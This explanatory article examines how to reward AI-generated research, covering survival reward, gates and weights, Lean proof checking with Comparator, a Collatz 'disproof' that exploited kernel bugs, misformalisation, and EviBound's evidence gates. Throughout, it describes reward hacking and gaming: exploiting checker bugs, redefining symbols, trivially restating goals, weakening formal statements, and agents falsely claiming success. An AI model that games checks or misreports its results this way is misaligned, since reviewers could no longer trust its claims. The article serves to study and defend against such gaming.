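# Making checkability a condition of reward for AI-generated research

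## What a checkability condition is and what problem it answers

A checkability condition is a rule that a research claim earns reward only if it comes with something a third party can use to test it, such as a formal proof, a program that runs, a dataset, or a prediction precise enough to be proved wrong. Such rules are older than AI research, but they matter more now that AI systems produce results faster than people can read them. In October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts at once. According to *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026), about 42% of the main results came with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. The other results came only as manuscripts, and OpenAI warned that some of them could have issues.

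Someone has to decide which results count as successes. The rule that takes the least work is to count a result as good until somebody finds a mistake in it. Reward given under this rule is survival reward. A result earns it as long as no one has found an error, however little anyone looked. A system trained this way can gain reward by being right or by making its errors hard to find.

### How AI research earns its reward

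Models can be trained to do research with reinforcement learning. A model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Scoring is easy when the task has a known answer, but research tasks seldom have one. A research plan "admits no verifiable answer" (Wang, Lu and colleagues, *PaperGym*, 2026), so developers use a grader instead. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), the grader is a language model that marks each plan against a rubric, which another model extracted from documents written by experts. But if the question and the marking criteria come from the same part of a paper, a model can earn the reward by paraphrasing the question. *PaperGym* reports this kind of leakage at 11.9% to 34.1% in existing datasets, and reduces it to 3.7% by taking the question from a paper's goal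 and background and the criteria from its method and experiments.

Developers can also select among a model's outputs instead of training it. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) gives an algorithm for this: sample a batch of ideas, run each one, keep those that beat a baseline, ask the model for variants of the keepers plus some fresh ideas, and repeat. That loop scores ideas by experiment. Other loops use a reviewer model, and *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) warns that the generator then optimises for the reviewer's biases. Work with confident phrasing or a familiar section structure can pass review whether or not the result is right. Selection also means that a reader who sees the best of fifty runs may never learn about the other forty-nine.

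Another kind of reward is credit for a finished piece of work, such as a fee or acceptance at a conference. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) imitates this with an automated reviewer that follows the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The reviewer gave papers from The AI Scientist, a system that carries out and writes up machine learning research, an average score that came close to the borderline for a conference workshop. Referees, human or automated, mostly see the paper and look for faults in it. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that this kind of review once worked tolerably because a plausible paper took expertise and time to produce, which kept out a good deal of bad work. AI has reduced the work of producing a paper far more than the work of verifying one.

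### Why survival reward favours claims that are hard to check

A claim is a statement that a researcher puts forward as true. An artifact is the code, data, log, trained model or formal proof that the researcher submits with the claim. The detection probability of a check is the chance that the check exposes a false claim.

Write *p* for the probability that a claim is true and *d* for the detection probability, and assume for now that checks never refute a true claim. A claim then survives in two ways: it is true, or it is false and the check misses it. The probability of survival is

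S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d) = 1 − (1 − p)d

Suppose one researcher makes the precise claim that a certain change to training cuts a model's false statements by at least ten percentage points on a named test set. Say the claim has a 0.6 probability of being true, and a check would catch it 90% of the time if it were false. It then survives the check with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64. Another researcher claims that models trained in some such way come to care about the truth in a deeper sense. Say this claim has a 0.3 probability of being true, and a check would catch it only 5% of the time if it were false. It then survives with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.965.

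So the vague claim earns about 50% more, though it is half as likely to be true. The incentives for changing a claim are worse. If the second researcher did all the work needed to make the vague claim certainly true, its probability of survival would rise by only 0.035. If the first researcher made the precise claim vaguer until its detection probability fell to 0.05, without changing how likely it was to be true, its probability of survival would jump from 0.64 to 0.98. To match the vague claim's survival while staying precise, it would have to be true with probability above 0.96. Readers learn almost nothing when the vague claim survives, since about 31% of such surviving claims are true, compared with 30% before checking.

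The assumption that true claims always survive overstates how reliable checkers are. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang et al., 2025) treats automated checkers as both passing wrong answers and rejecting right ones. Dropping the assumption probably makes the bias stronger, because wrongful rejections fall on the claims that checkers can test. If the check on the precise claim rejects 5% of true cases, the claim's probability of surviving drops from 0.64 to 0.61.

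Detection probabilities do vary this much in practice. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) studied checks that are reliable when they reject an answer, but that can pass a wrong answer because they missed the fault. The public test cases for programming problems caught 82–91% of wrong programs. Checks of format and basic constraints caught 35–56% of wrong answers to logic puzzles, and a language model checking its own mathematics for errors caught 9–13%.

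They also trained models on such passes, which is about as close as published experiments come to a pure survival reward. On a set of competition programming problems where the tests caught about nine wrong programs in ten, rewarding passes raised a small model's true success rate on a single attempt from 25% to 37%. But with 512 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 48.5% of the problems and the untrained one 51.1%, so training had narrowed the range of solutions it could find. A variant that penalised failures and never rewarded a pass reached 67% with 512 attempts, though only 27% with one. Survival reward therefore has some value where detection is high. But the experiments leave out the worst part of the problem, which is that a research agent has some choice over how to word its claim, and therefore over how easily anyone can catch it if it is wrong. In these experiments, every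 answer to a given problem faced the same tests.

### Gates and weights

The remedies fall into two families, gates and weights. A checkability condition is a gate, which means a claim earns no reward unless an artifact comes with it. Under a weight, every surviving claim earns a reward, scaled by the checking it went through. Scrutiny weighting is the exact version of a weight, in which the reward for survival is proportional to the chance that the checks actually made would have exposed an error if there were one.

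Both the gate and the scaled reward reverse the ranking in the example. If the gate requires a test script and its data, the vague claim has neither and earns 0, while the precise one still earns 0.64 on average. If the reward for survival instead equals the detection probability, the precise claim earns 0.9 × 0.64 = 0.576 on average and the vague one 0.05 × 0.965 = 0.048.

| Rule | Precise claim | Vague claim |
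|---|---|---|
| Survival reward | 0.64 | 0.965 |
| Gate | 0.64 | 0 |
| Weight | 0.576 | 0.048 |

In practice, gates and weights differ in how much the payer has to know. To apply a gate, the payer needs to confirm that the artifact exists and, under a stricter rule, that it passes an automatic test. Anyone can do this on the day of submission. To apply a weight, the payer needs an estimate of how good the checks were, which is harder to get and easier to dispute. But a weight avoids a gate's all-or-nothing cutoff. Under a gate, work on a question that admits no artifact earns nothing, however much the answer matters, which reduces coverage (the share of valuable research questions whose answers could meet the condition). Unlike a weight, a gate also gives the same reward to an artifact that nobody opens as to one that ten people have tried to break.

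One way to estimate detection probability is to plant errors and count how many the checkers find. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 known errors into ten psychology papers and had AI reviewers check them. The best system caught 71, the worst 30, and all of them together 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, meaning information deleted from the paper. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a similar test on astrophysics and machine learning papers, almost every system caught blatant errors more often than subtle ones. One reviewer found 53% of the planted numerical errors in the astrophysics papers and 9% of the planted citation errors.

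A single detection figure per reviewer would therefore be a poor weight. It would over-reward claims that are weak because of what the author left out, and vague claims are often weak in this way. Litvak also cautions that the study did not count false alarms and that nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble real ones.

### What a gate can demand

Four kinds of evidence recur, and each leaves something open.

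- A formal proof establishes that a formal statement follows from the axioms. It cannot establish that the formal statement means what the author said in words; a mismatch there is a misformalisation.
- Runnable code establishes that a program produces a certain output. The program may still be the wrong one: *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) lists code that runs successfully while implementing the wrong algorithm among the recurring failures of AI research systems.
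- Data let a third party recompute the reported numbers, but they cannot show how the author collected them or what the author threw away.
- A prediction fixed in advance can sink a claim by failing. If it comes true the claim is still standing, which is weaker than being proved, since a wrong theory can get an outcome right.

Eigner and colleagues give a general account of what goes wrong in the first three. Every check involves a claim, an artifact and a verdict, so it can fail in two ways. The verdict may be wrong about the artifact, which a good tool prevents, or the artifact may not match the claim, which no tool prevents. In AI research, the AI system usually writes the artifact from the researcher's words. If the script uses a different subset of the data from the one in the paper, the verdict is accurate for the script but doesn't apply to the paper's claim.

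The four also differ in strength. Ding and colleagues rank checks on an eight-step ladder by whether a pass entails that the claim is true and whether an agent can pass without justifying the claim. Proof assistants (programs that check formal proofs) are at the top, executable tests come next, and a model's opinion of its own output is at the bottom. Most research by language-model agents relies on the lower steps.

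### Checkable, checked, correct and important

People often slide from one of these words to the next.

A claim is checkable if somebody could test it. Checkability is a matter of degree. Of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Once somebody has tested a claim, it is checked, and it then matters how likely the test was to find a fault.

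Correctness depends on the facts, and neither of the other two guarantees it. A checked claim may be false because the check was weak or addressed the wrong statement, and an unchecked claim may well be true. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a strict program that traces the numbers in AI-written papers back to the agents' files. Most of the numbers it could not certify were in fact traceable, so a payer who treated uncertified numbers as false would have punished much honest reporting.

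A checkability condition covers the validity of a result, not its importance. Ma separates validity, meaning whether the evidence supports the claim, from novelty and significance, and limits his proposal to validity. A correct proof of a lemma that nobody needs will meet the condition, and if the payment is flat, it will earn as much as a proof of a deep theorem. An agent that wants steady income then has a reason to produce such lemmas.

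### Earlier forms of the idea

The philosopher Karl Popper made testability the mark of science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he noticed as a young man that Einstein's theory of relativity was risky in a way that Freud's and Adler's theories were not. Relativity implied that light bends towards massive bodies, which was highly improbable on the Newtonian view, and Eddington's observations in 1919 could have refuted it. Popper thought no human behaviour could refute psychoanalysis. He asked scientists to specify beforehand which observations would refute a theory. He called a theory that passes such a test "corroborated", never "verified". He did not think untestable ideas were worthless, and he allowed that in practice one contrary observation is seldom enough to reject a theory, because the observation may itself be wrong.

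Popper also held that the more a theory tells us, the less probable it is. In the survival example, the precise claim was the more probable one. Reversing the probabilities only helps the vague claim, which survives with probability 0.995 if it is true with probability 0.9. Under survival reward, a researcher who follows Popper's advice is less likely to be rewarded, because a claim that tells us more is more likely to be wrong and, if it is wrong, more likely to be caught.

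In computer science, *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) put this demand into practice as a way to safely run programs from strangers. The receiver publishes a safety policy, and the producer must attach a proof that the program obeys it. A small, fast validator checks the proof before the program runs. The producer does the hard work of finding the proof, and the receiver needs to trust only the validator and the policy. Most tampering with the program or the proof makes validation fail, and if validation still succeeds, the altered program is also safe.

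The gate guarantees only what the policy requires. One of Necula's examples is a routine that adds up the integers in a list. The policy requires that it read only permitted memory and return an integer. It does not require that the integer be the sum, so a routine that always returned zero could also pass.

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, named in *Tulu 3* (2024), brought the checkability condition into the training of language models. The usual method at the time trained a second model to predict which answers people would prefer, and used its predictions as the reward. *Tulu 3* replaced that model with a verification function, which gives a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct and zero otherwise, and applied it to mathematics problems and to instructions that a program can check. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical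 survey, this makes the reward less noisy, but successes may be rare, so the difficulty moves to finding any answer that earns a reward. The survey adds that such rewards usually capture a narrow notion of quality, and recommends them as a complement to human judgement.

Unlike school mathematics problems, open research questions don't come with an answer to compare against. A developer who wants a verifiable reward for research therefore has to ask for a checkable artifact instead, and this substitution loses the least rigour in mathematics.

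## Mathematics that must come with a machine-checked proof

Very long proofs were hard to check even before AI systems began to write them. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson put forward a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the tightest way to pack spheres. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* reports that twelve referees at the *Annals of Mathematics* studied it for four years and then said they were 99% sure it was right. Hales decided that only a machine check could settle the matter. In 2003 he announced a project to check the whole proof by computer, and he finished it in 2014.

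AI models now write proofs much longer than his. Under survival reward, a flawed proof is more likely to pass if it is long, because referees are less likely to find one mistake among more pages. Rewarding only machine-checked proofs removes that advantage, since a computer can check every line.

### How Lean checks a proof

Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013. Since 2023 a non-profit that he co-founded, the Lean Focused Research Organization (FRO), has developed it, according to Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*. Mathematicians who use Lean have built Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that new proofs can draw on. The encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)* uses a small theorem about the word "and" as an example. It can be written like this:

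```
theorem and_flip (a b : Prop) (h : a ∧ b) : b ∧ a :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The text before `:=` is the formal statement. It means that for any propositions a and b, if "a and b" is true, then "b and a" is true. The text after `:=` is the proof term. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as a program of that type. A proof of "a and b" is a pair consisting of a proof of a followed by a proof of b. The theorem's proof therefore takes such a pair, named h, and returns its parts in the opposite order. If the author forgot to swap them, the new pair would have a proof of a where the statement requires a proof of b, and Lean would reject the proof.

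Authors rarely write long proof terms themselves. They write tactics, which are instructions for building a proof, and for this theorem the single tactic `grind` is enough. A large program called the elaborator turns the tactics into a proof term and passes it to the kernel, a much smaller program that only checks the term against the rules of Lean's logic. Bugs in the elaborator do little harm, because the kernel checks whatever it produces. Necula's proof-carrying code divides the work in the same way.

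Whether the kernel accepts a proof depends on what else is in the file. An author can write `sorry` as a placeholder for a proof, or declare a new axiom, even a false one. Lean therefore has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics needs at most three: `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. If any step is missing, the list includes `sorryAx`.

AI-written proofs have needed this second check. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025), a discussion on Zulip, the Lean community's chat forum, Niels Voss collected earlier cases. In April 2025, a user noticed that some of the proofs in the paper on DeepSeek-Prover V2, a theorem-proving model, were false. A bug in an old version of Lean could let a failed search insert `sorry` without a warning, and the model's proofs relied on it. Listing the axioms each proof used would have exposed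 the false ones.

### From a verdict to a reward

A developer can turn these checks into a training signal by giving a reward of 1 when a proof passes and 0 when it fails. Companies already use reinforcement learning to train models to write Lean. According to The Decoder's *Mistral's open-source Leanstral 1.5 aces formal math benchmarks*, Mistral AI used it as one stage in training Leanstral 1.5, which the company says solves 587 of the 672 university competition problems in the PutnamBench benchmark.

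The kernel's approval alone is too weak a basis for a reward. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, and counts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious. Lean is very easy to customise, and a Lean file can include metaprograms, which are programs that run while Lean processes the file. These metaprograms can redefine ordinary symbols so that a trivial statement looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, or tamper with the computer doing the checking.

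Lean's *Comparator* is a program for judging proofs from people or models that the payer doesn't trust. It works like this:

1. The payer writes a challenge file, which contains the theorem to prove with `sorry` where the proof should go.
2. The model submits a solution file, which contains the same theorem with a full proof.
3. Comparator builds both files in a sandbox, so that a program hidden in the solution cannot reach the rest of the computer.
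4. It exports both as plain data, with the definitions and proof terms but no code that could run.
5. It compares the two statements, along with every definition that they depend on.
6. It confirms that the proof uses only the axioms on the payer's list.
7. It runs the exported proof through Lean's kernel and, if the payer wants, through nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language.

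The Lean FRO built Comparator for competitions in which language models submit Lean proofs. Lean also has a public leaderboard that uses it to score submissions automatically. The checks catch different faults:

| Fault in a submission | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| A missing step or an extra assumption | The list of axioms |
| A theorem added without a kernel check | Running the stored proofs through the kernel again |
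| Symbols redefined to make the theorem easier | Comparison with the challenge file |
| A proof that exploits a bug in the kernel | Another kernel without a matching bug |
| A challenge file with the wrong statement in it | A person who knows the mathematics |

A model can also game Comparator if the payer leaves part of the question open. Suppose the payer wants to know whether a conjecture is true, and the challenge file asks the model to supply a proposition, meant to be either "true" or "false", and prove that it is equivalent to the conjecture. The model can supply the conjecture itself. Every statement is equivalent to itself, so the proof takes one line and Comparator accepts it. All Lean tasks of this kind need an additional check, possibly by a human.

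Rewards make such tricks more likely. When someone proposed in November 2024 to pay for Lean proofs through a blockchain, Lean users immediately thought of ways to cheat. Mario Carneiro, who works on another independent checker, lean4lean, pointed out that money would give people a reason to look for exploits. Training a model with a reward likewise encourages exploits, and a model can make far more attempts than a person can.

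### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* describes the procedure behind the Collatz conjecture: if a number is even, halve it; if it is odd, triple it and add one. The conjecture is that repeating this from any positive whole number always leads to 1. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" that he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it, but it was not a valid proof.

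*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, posted by skybrian, quotes at length from a post-mortem on de Moura's website. The proof relied on two unrelated bugs, one in Lean's kernel and one in the old version of nanoda. When Lean's kernel processed a certain complicated kind of data type, it lost part of the definition and so never checked that part. This made it possible to prove a contradiction, from which anything follows, including the negation of the Collatz conjecture. Nanoda did check the part that Lean's kernel missed, but the old version failed to verify a name elsewhere in the proof term. The disproof filled the part that Lean's kernel skipped with an expression that the old nanoda would wrongly accept.

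An ordinary Lean file could not have triggered the kernel bug, because the elaborator checks the part that the kernel skipped. The disproof used a metaprogram to bypass the elaborator. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that the bug was also exploitable through Comparator, so using Comparator would not have been enough.

On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and Lean's developers had a fix an hour later. Nanoda's bug already had a fix, because Jeremy Chen had found it independently. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO suggested another explanation, that models had recently become strong enough to find such bugs.

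Other bugs from the same months support Breitner's explanation. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The bug did not affect Comparator, and Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) fixed it on July 22. In September, Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) fixed three more that adversarial testing with AI had uncovered, and added further defensive checks to the kernel.

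Is a second kernel still worth running? Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual argument, that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be in another. If two kernels have detection probabilities d₁ and d₂, and their misses are unrelated, a false proof gets past both with probability

(1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)

If two kernels each detect a false proof with probability 0.99, and their misses are independent, one false proof in 10,000 gets past both, compared with one in 100 for a single kernel. This estimate is fair for honest mistakes but too optimistic when a prover searches for a proof that exploits a bug in each kernel, as the Collatz disproof did. Even then, the prover needs two bugs instead of one, and both must be unfixed at the same time. The current version of nanoda did not have the bug that the disproof relied on.

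An extra kernel can also catch a bug only if it doesn't share it. Lean4lean had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its developers had ported that part of the code from Lean. With another bug, it was nanoda that accepted the false proof, and Lean Language Reference reports that lean4lean was probably unaffected. No single extra checker would have caught both bugs, so a developer who rewards Lean proofs should run several and keep them up to date. The Lean FRO has promised to invest in more checkers.

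### What passed in autumn 2026

The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on October 6 belong to 372 families of related results, according to The Indian Express. OpenAI had warned about the ones without a Lean proof, and a day later it withdrew three manuscripts. One had a sign error that invalidated an argument and a construction, and the other two depended on it. Of the 719 that remained, 300 had a Lean proof of their main result.

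A sign error that breaks an argument also breaks a faithful Lean version of it. Lean's kernel would reject that version at once, while a human reader might take weeks to notice the error. The other 419 manuscripts still need human readers. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology, Delhi, objected to releasing unverified proofs in bulk and leaving researchers to check them unpaid. Releasing only the formalised results would have avoided this problem, but OpenAI would also have held back hundreds of results that may well be correct.

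On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that all zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2, apart from a known, regular series of exceptions. The function is closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code, but no readable proof, because the machine-written draft was more than 250,000 pages long. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reported that he admitted in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his account of them "might make zero sense". He said that the Lean code should settle any doubt.

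The verdict came a day later. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which the Lean FRO endorsed, expressed "full confidence" that the proof is correct. The communities used four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published on November 12, before anyone had seen the proof:

- **Is the formal statement right?** It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
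- **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people had compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported file.
- **Does the code prove that statement?** Comparator and a second, independent tool both matched the theorem to Mathlib's statement.
- **Is the proof valid?** Several kernels accepted the export. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, relative to set theory.

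Sutherland (2026) published a detailed log from MIT in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 modules compiled, and the five main theorems depended only on the three standard axioms. Nanoda accepted the full export in about 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three. Five modules reached lean4lean's default limit on computing steps and passed once Sutherland raised it. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron could not check the proof because they did not support one of its data types. Sutherland also published the exported file, so anyone whose computer has about 50 GB of memory can run con-leche on it. This matters because he ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which might seem too close to the source of the proof.

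The library was built for Lean 4.33.1, but the three kernel fixes in September came with version 4.34.0, so the separate checkers matter more than the fact that the code compiled. According to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), neither Sutherland's run of Lean's own kernel on the full export nor his complete Comparator run had finished by the November 22 update. The communities' statement lists Lean's official kernel among the checkers that had already accepted the export, so presumably someone else's run finished first.

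The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, and its website still listed the problem as unsolved on November 22, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that a solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. A Lean proof does not meet these rules by itself, even if several kernels accept it. The prize works more like survival reward, although a claimed solution to a famous problem gets far more scrutiny than most claims.

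### When the formal statement is wrong

No kernel can catch misformalisation. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated statement, name it `TheRiemannHypothesis` and prove it, even if the statement has nothing to do with Riemann. Alpöge's proof was fairly safe from this because he used Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis, which is short enough to read in full. Under that definition, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. A reader also has to trust Mathlib's definition of the zeta function.

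Most problems have no such definition ready. AI developers have targeted the hundreds of open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Google DeepMind researchers claimed that their system AlphaProof Nexus had solved nine of 353, according to The Indian Express. Before such problems can be stated in Lean, somebody has to define the objects in them. In the discussion that Rute started, Joseph Myers noted that Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's collection of open problems in Lean, contained over 4,000 lines of supporting material that was not yet in Mathlib. A mistake in any of those definitions could change the meaning of every problem that uses it.

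A conjecture by Erdős and Ernst Straus shows how small the mistake can be. They conjectured that for every whole number n from 2 upwards, 4/n is the sum of three fractions with 1 on top, as in 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. Suppose a model translates this into Lean as follows:

```
theorem erdos_straus (n : ℕ) (h : 2 ≤ n) :
    ∃ x y z : ℕ, 0 < x ∧ 0 < y ∧ 0 < z ∧
      4 / n = 1 / x + 1 / y + 1 / z
```

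This statement has a mistake that is easy to miss. `ℕ` stands for the natural numbers, and Lean rounds down when it divides one natural number by another. If n is greater than 4, both 4/n and 1/2 round down to 0, so x = y = z = 2 always works. The cases n = 2, 3 and 4 are just as easy. Lean's kernel would accept the proof, the list of axioms would show no problem, and Comparator would pass the proof if the challenge file had the same mistake. Writing `(4 : ℚ)` fixes the statement by making Lean use fractions.

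If the same model writes the statement and the proof, it gains from a mistake like this, because the wrong statement is easier to prove. Comparator addresses this by having the payer write the statement. That works well for famous problems, but Timothy Chow argued in the same discussion that it is much harder for an arbitrary lemma in a preprint, because an average referee can't easily tell whether the Lean theorem matches the one in the paper. OpenAI's 300 formalised results probably include many of this harder kind, so their Lean proofs deserve less confidence than Alpöge's until somebody who knows the subject has read the statements.

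A formal proof may also fail to match the paper's argument. OpenAI claimed a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and released a Lean formalisation with it. In a preprint, other researchers argued that the formal proof did not correspond to the argument in the paper, The Indian Express reported. Such a mismatch is less serious than proving the wrong theorem, because the theorem is still true if the formal statement is correct. But people who study the paper to learn why the theorem is true are studying an argument that Lean never checked.

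### A bet on the next flawed proof

After the Collatz case, two people who work on formal verification publicly bet $256, with the winnings going to charity, on whether a flawed AI-generated proof would soon fool experts. Max, who has about eight years' experience with formal methods and also works in security, bet that one would. Thomas, who writes and reviews metaprograms at the Mathlib Initiative, bet against it. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers examine and discuss it on Zulip, and the flaw takes at least 48 hours to come out. The flaw can be a subtle misformalisation or a bug in Lean.

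Max argues that financial incentives will lead AI developers to train models heavily on Lean, because they want tasks with verifiable rewards and theorem proving is probably the best one available. Reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat, and he sees no reason why Lean should be an exception. He finds it less obvious that the cheating will get past human experts, but he expects it to, because models are improving quickly and code can be very hard for people to read. He has also learned from security work not to assume that any system is safe.

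Thomas agrees with much of this. He expects more bugs in Lean's kernel and expects models to exploit them. But he thinks that experts will notice quickly:

- A flawed proof has to pass through the exported file, which contains no running code, so experts can inspect it safely.
- Exploits tend to be brittle. When Lean prints the malformed definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary source code and reads it back in, it reports an error.
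- Metaprograms that interfere with checking have to use a limited set of unusual commands, which people can search for.
- The Lean community has many people who know these tricks.

Thomas is more worried about size. He thinks experts can audit a small file by hand, but a small exploit inside a huge file would be harder to find. Alpöge's proof is the sort of file he had in mind. The communities certified it about a day after its release, which would have been too soon to catch a flaw that took 48 hours to find. But an exploit in it would have had to get past many checkers at once, including two that have been proved correct.

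Misformalisation looks like Max's better chance. Running more kernels doesn't prevent it, and Thomas admits that his analysis barely covers mistakes in the trusted statement. Such a mistake could plausibly go unnoticed during two days of discussion if the result interests specialists but nobody has studied its definitions closely.

Both of them think the risk goes beyond Lean's reputation, because a model that learns to get false proofs past the kernel and its developer's monitoring has probably also learned to deceive people. They still want developers to train models to write formal proofs, but with much more care about what the reward encourages.

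### What a correct proof leaves out

Terence Tao, a Fields Medallist, has an objection that would apply even if all these problems were solved and models earned rewards only for true theorems with correct statements. In a lecture at Caltech on October 9, he argued that solving problems is only a means to broader ends in mathematics, and that further "blind optimization" of problem-solving is now "actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics". He compared open problems to lighthouses, which help mathematicians navigate but are not their destination. People often learn more from failed attempts and partial progress than from the final solution. If an AI system solves the problem too early, they may never explore the other approaches.

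A reward for Lean proofs has this bias. A failed attempt earns nothing, even if it shows why a natural approach can't work, and a clear explanation earns no more than an unreadable one. Alex Kontorovich, a Rutgers University mathematician who has edited a journal, similarly says in the Simons Foundation's article that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 is 35, but mathematicians still have to judge whether a result is interesting.

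The Riemann proof gives some support to both sides. The communities that certified it said they looked forward to work explaining its new ideas, and Alpöge intends to understand the argument and write it up properly. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had published a draft explanation by November 22, according to unwire.hk. So a proof that nobody understands can be a starting point for the kind of work Tao values. But that work began because the problem was famous. Nobody is likely to write explanations for hundreds of minor theorems, and the reward for a Lean proof does not include any credit for explaining it.

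According to the Indian Express, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* warns that questions suited to AI may get priority as technology companies become more involved in mathematics. Requiring a Lean proof could make that worse, because it would favour the subjects whose definitions are already in Mathlib. The requirement would help with another problem the newspaper says the declaration raises, which is that AI models produce plausible arguments that are hard to tell apart from correct proofs, putting reviewers under growing pressure. Sixteen researchers drafted the declaration over eight months, following a conference at Leiden University in September 2025. Hundreds of people have signed it, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it.

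## Research agents whose claims must trace to a recorded run

Most AI research has no theorem for a proof checker to verify. A typical machine learning paper instead reports a program's score. Whoever rewards the research can still require the record of the run that produced the score: the code, settings, log and output files. An evidence gate checks for this record and excludes a claim from the final report if the record is missing.

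Most of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues surveyed were not published with enough detail for an outsider to apply such a gate. Fifteen would have failed a requirement to provide random seeds or execution traces. Sixteen were published with an account of how the reported result was chosen. These figures are rough because one person classified the systems, and a second reader, who classified ten of them from their abstracts, agreed about result selection only 60% of the time. Nobody tested whether the released code still runs.

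### EviBound's two gates

Chen (2025), in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, describes a system in which agents must agree on the evidence for a claim before they run anything. Suppose an agent wants to report that it trained CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to a validation loss of 1.234. (Validation loss measures a model's error on examples it did not train on.) The claim goes through these steps:

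1. Planning agents write a contract. It gives an identifier for the run, lists the files that must exist at the end (the trained model, a file of metrics and a training log) and sets a range for each number, such as a loss between 0 and 5.
2. At the approval gate, the system rejects a contract that has missing fields, metrics without a range, or placeholders such as "TBD". Three agents must also approve it, each with a confidence of at least 0.7.
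3. The code runs. It logs its settings, metrics and files to MLflow, a widely used program for tracking machine learning experiments.
4. At the verification gate, a script asks MLflow whether the run exists, whether it finished and whether every promised file is there. The script can also check that the logged numbers are within their ranges.
5. The claim enters the report together with the run's identifier, so a reader can look up the run.

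The gate checks files more strictly than numbers. In the published algorithm, the check on numbers applies only if the contract has a `required_metrics` field. Chen's sample contract doesn't have one, so the gate would skip the check. Even when the check applies, the script compares the logged number with the allowed range, not with the number in the report. One of Chen's examples of the problem is a report that claims 94.3% accuracy when the metrics file shows 76.2%. This report would pass if the contract allowed anything from 50% to 100%.

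The order of events also leaves a loophole. If a number falls outside its range, the system sends the task back to have its contract refined, so the agents may be able to change the criterion after seeing the result.

Working alone, Chen tested EviBound on eight tasks she designed, each taking two to eight minutes. All the agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and each setup attempted each task once. Agents given only prompts to reflect and criticise themselves claimed success on all eight tasks but had verifiable evidence for none. With only the verification gate, Chen counted two false claims out of eight. With both gates, she counted none, as seven tasks passed and the approval gate blocked the other. The total time rose from 24 minutes with no gates to 26 with both.

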